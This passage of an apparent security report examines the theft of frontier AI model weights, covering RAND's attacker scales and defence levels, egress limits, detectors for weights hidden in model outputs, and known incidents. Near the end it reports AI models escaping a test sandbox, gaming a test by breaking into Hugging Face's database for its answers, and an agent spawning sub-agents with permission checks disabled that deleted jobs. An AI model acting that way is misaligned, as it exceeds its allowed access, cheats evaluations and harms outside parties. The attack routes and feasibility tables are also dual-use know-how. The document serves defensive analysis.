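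A thief may also settle for a less precise copy. RAND advises companies to assume that attackers will take only four bits of each weight, since models still work fairly well at that precision. To allow for further shortcuts, it recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than the space they occupy in memory. A 1 TB model would then count as 100 GB or less, and 100 GB takes 22 hours to copy at 10 Mbit/s or 13 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Brown and colleagues found in 2026 that compression can cut the transfer from months to days in some of the cases they modelled.

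### Protecting the file itself

Keeping fewer copies of the weights gives a thief fewer places to look. RAND warns that strong security around most copies achieves little if a less secure copy exists somewhere else. It recommends keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places and removing researchers' ability to make more copies. This slows researchers, who have to wait for access to an approved copy. It also doesn't reduce the number of copies used to serve customers, which a company cannot remove without serving fewer people. A company can most easily do without old training versions, forgotten experiments and any copies on laptops.

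Encryption protects copies that are not in use. If the company keeps the keys in a separate system, someone who steals only the file has a terabyte of data they can't read. If Yahoo had encrypted its whole backup this way, Belan would have needed the key as well. But some accounts and programs must be able to request the key, and an intruder who takes over one of them can request it too. For the most sensitive systems, RAND would allow no way to recover a lost key, because an attacker could also use the recovery method. A company that lost the key would then permanently lose that copy of the model.

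For ordinary work, an interface that lets staff use the weights without copying them can simply accept and return text. Researchers who adjust a model need more, and RAND suggests giving them two functions, one that runs data forward through the model and one that passes corrections back. Neither returns the weights. The security team has to check every such function carefully, because even a harmless-looking function that returned one weight at a time would let a program copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times.

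Strict interfaces mainly hinder research. RAND notes that popular tools for finding faults in models, and for studying how they work inside, require full access to the weights. A company that adopted such interfaces would have to rebuild these tools or do without them. Alternatively, it could let researchers work freely in a sealed room, on computers with no network connection or usable ports. That allows any kind of experiment, but only for people who can come to the room, and guards have to stop them from carrying storage devices in or out.

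RAND listed several conditions that confidential computing must meet to protect the weights while a model runs. The chip must create the decryption key inside its sealed area and keep it there. It must run only audited and signed code, and that code must release nothing except the model's answers. The sealed area must also withstand attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not. Because every software change needs a new audit, the technique is expensive for a company that changes its software often. RAND also described a stricter device that would hold the weights permanently and have no function for releasing them, but knew of nobody who had built one.

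Forensic watermarks can help a company trace a theft, though they don't prevent one. Brown and colleagues hid a short message in one layer of a model, recording when and where the company had made that copy. Adding the message took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after training the model further. They did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A company could use such a mark to find out which data centre a stolen copy came from, but not if an intelligence service kept the copy to itself.

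### Limits on what can leave

Egress limits cap how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. They take advantage of the weights' size, the one property that favours the defender. A limit that hardly affects someone sending text can make a terabyte take years to copy out.

For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests keeping the total output below, for example, 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that limit is 10 GB a year, so copying the whole file would take a century. RAND also gives the example of a connection that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, which would take about 285 years to release a terabyte. RAND converts this rate to about 100 bits per second, but it is actually about 110 bytes, or nearly 900 bits, per second.

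Another of its examples is much looser. Each approved researcher could take out 1 GB a month, and the company might approve 50 accounts. One account would take 83 years to release a terabyte, but all 50 could release 600 GB a year, or 60 per cent of the model, far above the suggested 1 per cent. A limit on each account therefore protects the weights only if the company also limits the total.

For stronger protection, RAND would limit how much data each connection can carry out of the place where the weights are stored, perhaps to 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, though it says the right figure needs more research. It would enforce the limit with hardware, such as a cable too slow to carry more, so that even an intruder who controls all the software could not exceed it.

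The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful for preventing theft and had little effect on legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND did not settle the question.

A rough calculation gives both sides some support. A yearly limit of 5 per cent of 1 TB is 50 GB, or 137 megabytes a day. In the model of Brown and colleagues, each user receives ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes, so one protected system could serve about 4,600 people a day within the limit. A service with 100 million daily users would need about 22,000 such systems, each with its own copy of the weights. That might work for plain text, but the limit could leave expensive chips idle, and people who use AI to write software receive far more than ten pages a day. If each user also received one 1.5-megabyte image,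 the same system could serve only about 90 people a day.

To ease the problem with images and speech, Brown and colleagues suggest that the company keep the language model on servers that send out only text, and have other machines turn that text into pictures or sound. The text servers can then have a low limit even if the service as a whole sends out a great deal. The sceptics still have a point about large services, because an intruder who controlled 20 systems, each limited to sending out 5 per cent of the model's size a year, could take out a complete copy in that time.

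A company cannot cut a public service's outgoing data to zero, because the servers have to send answers. An intruder who controls a server could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes having a second system check whether the model would have produced those answers. By the paper's estimate, a theft that would otherwise take two days would take more than a year if the thief had to evade this check. The check detects hidden data but does not block it, and the company has to pay for the extra computing.

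A company that checks millions of answers also has to limit false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) offers a statistical test that the company can apply after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level chosen in advance. In trials on four models, the test did not catch some very slow leaks within 250 answers. Leaks that slow are poorly suited to stealing a terabyte, but they could still expose a password or a key.

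### Anthropic's limits since May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits around the systems that hold its weights. In a longer report that month, it called the limits more experimental than its other new measures, most of which followed established practice elsewhere. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before somebody noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. To set the limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. Anthropic said this work had already helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

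In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said only that the limits made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It also described controls that stop anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's own area. These controls complement an egress limit because a copy between two storage accounts at the same cloud provider may never pass through the connection that the company has slowed down.

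Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, still listed egress limits among its ten controls, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic had blacked out caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the limits have exceptions. Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company's computing clusters now blocked all outbound traffic by default. Because this block restricts where data can go and egress limits restrict how much can be sent, an intruder facing both would have to find a permitted destination and then send the file there slowly.

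Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* expressed doubt that this would be feasible within one to two years. By October the company had built prototypes of isolated networks and was running real work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights.

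None of these statements gives the rate at which data can leave. Keeping that rate secret denies attackers useful information, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from calculating how long a theft would take.

### Routes around the calculation

The formula applies to a thief who sends the file through a connection that the company limits or monitors, but backups may travel another way. Backup systems move very large files, often to another site or another company, so a terabyte sent to backup looks normal. A thief who breaks into the site where the backups are stored faces only the limits in force there. Encryption keys stored separately are the best protection in that case, provided the company has not also backed them up with the files.

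Someone inside the building may be able to copy the weights without using the network. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, and a portable drive that writes 1 GB per second can store that much in about 17 minutes. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of theft from their model. RAND's remedies include blocking ports with glue, banning phones and other devices near the machines, and letting nobody work alone on the most sensitive systems. A criminal intermediary working from another country with stolen logins cannot carry a drive out of the building, but a handler could recruit someone who can. In October 2026 Anthropic added physical security to its goals because it was building more data centres of its own.

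Some employees have permission to move the whole file. A company that opens a data centre, or offers its model through a partner, has to send the weights there, which would take 20 years under a limit of 5 per cent a year. It therefore needs a way to bypass the limit, and whoever controls that bypass can copy the model in hours. RAND would allow no more than 20 people to make copies and require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each one. Anthropic requires anyone who wants access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. An intermediary who had taken over one employee's account would still have to deceive that second person or take over another account.

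## What experts think each kind of attacker can do

A rule that two people must approve access to the weights will stop some intruders and only delay others, depending on their skill, time and money. There are no statistics on thefts of frontier weights, so companies and regulators rely on expert judgement. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the main collection of these judgements. It introduced a scale of attackers, from OC1 to OC5, and a matching scale of defences, from SL1 to SL5. Later work on AI security has largely kept both scales.

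### How RAND collected the estimates

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen held senior jobs at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more used to work at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six from the wider security industry and two experts on insider threats.

The researchers kept an attack route on their list of 38 if they found a real attack that had used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. They also kept a few because several experts testified to non-public cases, which outsiders cannot check.

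The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). RAND showed them draft scores, asked for objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong, so few people may have examined the scores that nobody disputed. The final scores are therefore RAND's judgement of where opinion centred rather than averages of the 32 experts' answers.

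The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, such as ordinary cloud protection and multifactor authentication. For attacks on a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed the victim had that defence. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain. Taking over a random office computer with no useful permissions does not count.

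The estimates also account for the attacker's willingness to try. Military takeover of a site scores only 2 for the most capable states, presumably because few governments would send soldiers to seize a model.

Each score covers one operation against one target, so an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed than the score suggests. A route that works 10 per cent of the time scores 1, but ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once.

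RAND gives conflicting explanations of what its scores measure. According to its notes on interpreting them, each score describes the most capable attacker in its grade, but according to the note under the table, it describes an arbitrary attacker in that grade. The difference could be large for OC3, which includes both famous criminal gangs and disgruntled employees.

### Five grades of attacker

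RAND defines each grade by the resources that an operation can draw on:

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
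| OC4 | 100 people with varied experience | A year | Up to $10 million | State help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State help, plus access built up over decades |

OC3 also covers insiders, who usually have less skill and money than a gang but already have access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures needed only partly overlap.

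Each grade describes an operation rather than the organisation running it, so a capable gang is running an OC2 operation when it attacks at random. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. An AI company that expects a state to attack it therefore has to consider how much that state wants its model.

### The scores for logins and other routes

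RAND scored four routes that involve credentials. They appear first in this table, followed by some routes on which criminals and states differ more:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking people (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access from a first account | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
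| Finding a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a ready supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Intercepting communications | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A criminal gang scores within one point of the most capable states on the credential routes. An intelligence service therefore loses little capability by leaving the login theft to criminals, which supports the threat model. States have a much larger advantage in zero-days, interception and planting employees.

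RAND counts eight routes that are infeasible for criminals but feasible for states. In its table, nine routes score 1 for OC1 to OC3, so RAND probably left military takeover out of its count. None of the nine is a credential route.

Multiplying the scores is an unreliable way to estimate the chance of a whole theft. A gang has roughly a 70 per cent chance of succeeding with exposed credentials and a 90 per cent chance of expanding its access, which gives 63 per cent for both. But the two steps are not independent, because a company that is careless with logins is probably careless with permissions too. The calculation also leaves out copying the file, and it applies to a company with basic security, a level that a frontier developer should exceed.

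### Five grades of defence

RAND defined each security level as the protection needed against the category of attacker with the same number. Its wording is more cautious at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal gangs and insiders, while one could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would stop most top-priority operations by the leading states.

The lower security levels include much of the defence against stolen logins. SL1 includes multifactor authentication. SL2 requires physical security keys for sensitive work with the weights and keeps the weights off laptops. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, so a company at that level may still be exposed to an intruder who has taken over an employee's account.

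At SL3 the company assumes an attacker may already be inside or may know its systems better than the people who built them. It puts the weights in a few controlled places, lets staff use them only through restricted software, requires several people to approve sensitive actions, and watches for signs of misuse by employees. It also sets traps, such as fake files or systems that no honest employee would have reason to access.

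SL4 moves the most important protections from software into hardware, because a state with a supply of zero-days may be able to defeat any ordinary program. The security team needs people who have dealt with intelligence agencies and can find zero-days. The company also vets its investors and occasionally tests the integrity of its staff.

SL5 requires a company to keep all weights that are not serving customers on a completely isolated network. Nobody may work near them unsupervised, and the company must make its own software and hardware or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

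The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Two layers that the same stolen login can open do not count as independent.

RAND normally placed a security measure at the lowest level meant to stop attackers who scored above 1 on the route the measure blocks. SL3 may therefore leave out protection against a route on which a gang has, say, a 15 per cent chance of success. RAND adjusted the levels after further discussion with the experts and described them as a guide for security teams, not a complete standard.

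### Grading criminals who have a state's help

A criminal gang working alone falls into OC3. If an intelligence service gives it zero-days, intercepted messages or protection from arrest, the operation has some but not all of the resources of OC4.

The Yahoo intrusion, as prosecutors describe it, does not fit any single grade. It involved two hackers and a few officers, far fewer than the 100 people in RAND's definition of OC4. The known payments were small enough for OC2. But Belan had the legal cover RAND lists under OC4, and the group used Yahoo's network or its data for nearly three years, longer than the year RAND allows for OC4.

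A company that grades a partnership between a state and criminal hackers by the hackers alone would conclude that SL3 is enough, while one that grades it by the state may conclude that it needs SL5, which RAND thought nobody could yet build. RAND acknowledged that a single scale simplifies attackers and advised readers to adjust their defences where a threat differs from its grade.

RAND's definitions already apply to operations, so a defender can grade each step by the resources used at that step:

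| What the service supplies | Effect on the operation | Reasonable grade |
|---|---|---|
| A target and payment | The gang relies on its own skills and tools | OC3 |
| Protection from arrest | The gang can keep trying for years | OC3 in skill, OC4 or higher in persistence |
| Zero-days or intercepted messages | The gang's score on those routes may rise from 2 towards 4 | OC4 for the steps that use them |
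| Officers who take over after the break-in | State staff search the network and copy the file | OC3 before the handover, OC4 or OC5 after it |

An operation's budget is a poor guide to these grades. RAND gives the example of a powerful zero-day that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can reuse it at little extra cost, so a gang that borrowed it could use it in an operation with a much smaller budget.

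The service also has a reason not to lend a criminal a zero-day. Using a flaw in a widely used program risks revealing it, which could spoil the service's other operations, and the criminal might also use it for his own thefts. The service can share protection and information more easily. Prosecutors accuse Dokuchaev of giving Belan details of how the FSB tracked hackers, but they do not accuse the FSB of giving him a zero-day. For most partnerships, it is therefore better to start by assuming OC3 skill with unusual persistence than OC5 skill, though a frontier model may be valuable enough to justify more help.

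In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) rates attackers separately on technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The scheme was designed for developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights, but it suits partnerships between states and criminal hackers because an attacker can rate high on time without rating high on skill. It has no separate category for protection from arrest, which was probably the FSB's most useful contribution to the Yahoo operation, so a defender would have to add one.

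A company rarely knows at the start of an intrusion what help the hackers have, but it can prepare for the likely kinds. It needs to replace stolen credentials thoroughly and keep watching after it has removed an intruder, in case the criminals are persistent. It also needs another independent layer of defense against a borrowed zero-day, which may mean adopting some SL4 measures before it can meet all of SL4's requirements.

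### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed most about the weaker attackers and about ordinary hacking, which involves logins, software flaws and access controls, though they disagreed about which attackers have a ready supply of zero-days. They disagreed much more about bribery, supply chains, physical access and signals that leak from equipment. So the scores for a criminal using a stolen login are among the best supported in the study, while those for what a state might add are among the weakest.

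Experts' greater familiarity with criminal attacks may explain part of this pattern. Security companies investigate criminal intrusions every day and publish what they find, so experts have seen much of the same evidence. Few people know what a top-priority state operation looks like, and those who do usually cannot discuss it.

The experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures were those that would slow work, restrict collaboration or change a company's culture, including the limits on staff access and outgoing data. RAND's levels are a compromise between these views, so a company that meets SL4 would not satisfy every expert RAND interviewed.

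The experts also found it easier to agree on which measures belonged at a level than on which ones mattered most, which makes it harder for a company that can afford only some of them to choose. There was little dispute on a few points. Many experts independently stressed confidential computing and well-built basic security, which lets a team see and control its own systems. They generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

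### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level, SL5, into draft requirements. It comes from an industry task force, co-led by Thiergart, that began work in March 2025. The task force has about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. The first draft, from March 2026, concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

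The design has one protected area inside another. The outer area is a network for developing, training and using models internally, and it has no connection to any outside network. It can link several sites, but each link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights and run only code that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single site, and a physical limit on outgoing data should prevent a theft even if the other protections fail. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

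A criminal with a stolen password could not log in to an isolated network from abroad. RAND's experts gave gangs a 2 for reaching such a network but a 4 for bribing staff, so an intermediary might try bribery instead of stolen logins. To counter this, the draft sets out five levels of staff vetting. Only people at the highest level may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they may not work there alone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a state without the government's help.

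Developers also increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which exchange large amounts of data as they work. The limit on each enclave might make this impossible. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround in which sites exchange their results once a day on physical drives.

Chip makers still do not promise the protection against physical attack that RAND asked for in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated. Even a chip that runs only approved operations might leak data if an attacker combined several of those operations in an unexpected way.

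The draft is mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more value from using a model internally than from serving it to customers, so isolating the model would sacrifice less. The draft's isolated network does not protect the copies that serve customers, and RAND called for more research on how to protect those copies at SL5.

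### Secrets small enough to email

An intruder might also take the methods used to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's scales to these methods, drawing on a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up work with 20 experts. It lists 44 routes of attack, six of them new, including former employees, conversations designed to draw out information and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

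The experts thought even OC1 attackers could use several routes, including exposed credentials, social engineering and badly configured systems. These routes mostly depend on the defender's mistakes, so an attacker needs little skill. The experts were most worried about people, especially employees who reveal too much at conferences or in casual conversation.

These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked each expert whether an attack was feasible, yes or no, and converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A 5 on that scale would mean that nearly all the experts thought the attack was feasible, not that it would work more than 80 per cent of the time.

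An intermediary with one stolen login may be able to steal training methods even if the account cannot open the weights, because it may hold email or shared documents describing how the company trains its models. Limits on how much data can leave the network don't stop the theft of an idea that fits in a paragraph. The hacker could sell that description while still looking for a way to reach the weights.

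Stolen weights provide one model that works at once, while a stolen method is useful for building several generations of models. Using a method requires chips, data and engineers. A state with its own AI industry has these but a criminal does not, so a criminal who steals a method has more reason to look for a government customer.

Because methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, the main defence is to divide them up so that few employees know everything. This becomes much more burdensome at higher levels. At the fourth level, the company restricts foreign travel and reviews what staff publish. At the highest, it bans remote work on protected methods and may house employees on site. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered strict physical security essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money.

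### How AI tools change the estimates

RAND gave several reasons why its scores might have been too low even in 2024. States probably use some methods that defenders have not discovered, and many of the national security experts said that most major state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also marked some routes as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering and password cracking, two of the four credential routes.

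AI systems have since become capable hackers. An earlier study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helped people with hacking tasks. It found no statistically significant difference. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and they almost never solved the harder challenges.

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two of Anthropic's 4.6 models, with instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The tool solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. These challenges have known solutions, and a real company's network is larger and may have people watching it. Still, the human participants and the older models seem to have been the obstacle in the first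 study, not the difficulty of the tasks. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to do 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against technology companies and government agencies. The AI searched for flaws, moved through networks and extracted data with little human direction.

AI agents do most to raise the scores of weaker attackers. Gangs already had the maximum score of 5 for social engineering and for expanding their access, but an amateur with a capable agent may now be able to do what RAND expected of a skilled professional. RAND measured operations in people and months, and agents can reduce both.

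A gang could gain most in its supply of zero-days. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the need for "elite exploits" as the main obstacle to highly damaging worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. Elite exploits take control of widely used software without any action by the victim. GovAI's 2025 survey asked what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop them. The answers and GovAI's own model suggested billions of dollars in extra damage a year. The survey was about worms rather than theft, but the same ability would raise a gang's score for its supply of zero-days, which was 2 in 2024, compared with 4 for an OC4 operation.

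*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that fully autonomous hacking agents will reach criminal groups and less capable states as costs fall. Openly available models could speed this up. Zhang cites an estimate that these models trail the best closed models by six months to a year.

AI cannot give a hacker legal protection, tap a telephone network or place an officer in a data centre, as a state can. AI is therefore likely to narrow the gap between OC3 and OC4 more for software attacks than for attacks that depend on a government's powers. AI also reduces the labour a state needs, which weakens one reason to hire criminals. Deniability would remain a reason, and a less capable state might use AI agents and criminals together.

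Defenders can use the same tools. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on AI that writes more secure code as the fifth most important priority in AI security. Gekker and colleagues also recommend using AI to audit systems at scale. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. An AI company also has an advantage over an intruder because it can search its own source code, permissions and old messages without having to hide.

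Zhang argues that attackers need only one successful exploit while defenders must protect every route. He cites early polling of experts who thought the balance might favour attackers, at least in the short term. The argument is strongest for the first break-in, because a defender can still stop the theft at later steps. AI may therefore help a well-organised company more than it helps an intruder, but a company gains much less if it finds flaws faster than it can fix them.

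RAND's 2024 scores are probably too low for criminals with modern AI, and too high as predictions for a company with much better security than RAND assumed. Nobody has published new scores that correct both errors.

### The limits of expert judgement

Nobody knows whether attacks that RAND's experts gave a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success succeed that often, because there is no record of outcomes to compare the estimates with. Evidence from other industries helps to estimate the chance of success for single steps, such as logging in to an account with an exposed password, but not for a complete theft.

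The later documents are not independent confirmation either. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, also worked on the report about algorithmic insights and on the paper by Gekker and colleagues. RAND and the SL5 task force both thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. These people are well qualified, and some overlap is inevitable in a small field, but agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that worked separately.

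The scores also apply only to an attacker who is already considering an operation. They do not measure how many intelligence services want a particular company's weights, or how often a service would choose criminals over its own staff, so even accurate scores would not predict whether anyone will try one of these routes next year.

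## The record of AI companies so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and that still seems to be true a year later. AI companies disclosed many other security failures in 2026, but none was a theft of weights. When newspapers reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to Chinese state hackers, the Israeli news site Ynet pointed out that their reporting contained no evidence of a theft.

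RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks does not contradict this, because in both cases the weights got out through people who were allowed to have them.

### Two leaked models

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on an internet forum, and copies spread faster than Meta could get them removed. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at two bytes per parameter, about a twelfth of the size of Kimi K3. The leak didn't require breaking into Meta's network, because Meta had already given the weights to many outsiders, any of whom could share them by ignoring the licence.

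In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and people noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model the French company Mistral was selling. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The model was old and the copy compressed, but it still worked well enough for users to recognise it. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, which could help identify the customer.

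The public learned of both leaks within days because the leakers wanted other people to use the models. An intelligence service would want to keep a stolen model to itself.

### An intruder and an employee

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions. According to a July 2024 New York Times report, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

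This is the known case closest to the early steps of the threat model, because an outsider got into a frontier AI company and read about its methods. The company's reason for keeping quiet is weak, because a private individual can work for a government, as Baratov did.

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by an employee and involved no hacking. Beginning in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. While still at Google, he was negotiating with one Chinese start-up and founding another. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

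Prosecutors did not accuse an intelligence officer of directing Ding, and he took no model weights. His case mainly shows how slowly a large company may notice theft by a trusted employee. Google has one of the most respected security teams in the industry, but it worked out what he had done more than a year after the uploads began. The files were small enough that a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him.

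Source code has also leaked. In spring 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was introducing its restricted Mythos Preview model days after a source code leak (*Anthropic rolls out cyber AI model days after source code leak*).

### Contractors who reached a restricted model

Some contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to rate and test a model's answers, soon used Mythos Preview without permission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few of them exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

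Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get the weights or customer data, or reach the company's core network. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) still concluded from that week's "Mythos leak" that Anthropic's security did not seem good enough to safeguard dangerous capabilities.

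That judgement is fair about access to the model but goes too far if applied to the weights, which Anthropic guards with separate controls. The vetting of contractors is more worrying for this threat model. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms, and the vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 a hostile actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. North Korea's placed workers show that an intelligence service could have done this through an ordinary job application, without a hacker.

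### An AI agent as the intruder

In July 2026 Hugging Face warned that a break-in had exposed internal datasets and users' credentials. OpenAI then admitted that its models were responsible. The models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production database to look for answers to the test. They combined stolen credentials with zero-days, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

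No state or criminal was involved in this incident, and the models were looking for test answers, not another company's weights. But OpenAI had designed the environment to contain them, with almost no network access, and they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service they could reach. An intruder trying to get weights out of an isolated network faces a similar problem, and may now be able to use similar models to solve it. Many developers also keep private models on Hugging Face, so its users' credentials could be useful to a thief.

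### Has nobody stolen a model, or has nobody noticed?

There are good reasons to think that the lack of reported thefts means none has happened. A criminal who stole a frontier model would probably sell it, publish it or demand money for it, and others would hear about it. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, which would be a lot of unnecessary work for a company that already had Claude's weights. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an intelligence service might not share a stolen model with commercial developers, who would then have to explain where it came from.

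The absence of public reports is therefore much stronger evidence against theft by ordinary criminals than against theft by an intelligence service. If someone initially put the chance that ordinary criminals had stolen a frontier model at 20 per cent, and thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the public would have heard of such a theft, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8)). If the thief were an intelligence service, and the public had only a 25 per cent chance of hearing, the estimate would fall only from 20 per cent to about 16. The starting figures are invented, but the difference between the two results does not depend much on them.

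A company might also fail to notice. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters OpenAI had not noticed its agent's days-long hack of Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest incident Anthropic had reported to Congress, from April 2026, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed.

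In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nothing was monitoring these agents, and the company found out because the jobs were gone, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company believed the deletion was a mistake but could not confirm this because there was no record to check. Copying a file does no such damage, so a theft would not be discovered this way.

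These failures are only indirect evidence about the theft of weights, because they involved a company's own models, which its systems trusted, and because a terabyte leaving the network should be easier to notice than an agent misbehaving in a test. Still, in three of them the company learned what had happened from an outsider, from the damage, or from a search that began after a rival's admission.

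A company that notices a theft may not disclose it. Yahoo stayed silent for 21 months and OpenAI for more than a year. An AI company would have further reasons for silence, since an announcement would show other states that its model could be stolen and might bring in a government that wanted to control its work. But many employees and probably the FBI would know about a serious theft, and such secrets tend to reach journalists, as OpenAI's did.

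If ordinary criminals had stolen a model, the public would probably have learned of it. Outsiders have almost no way to know whether a state has quietly taken an older or less guarded model.

### Which thieves the companies promise to stop

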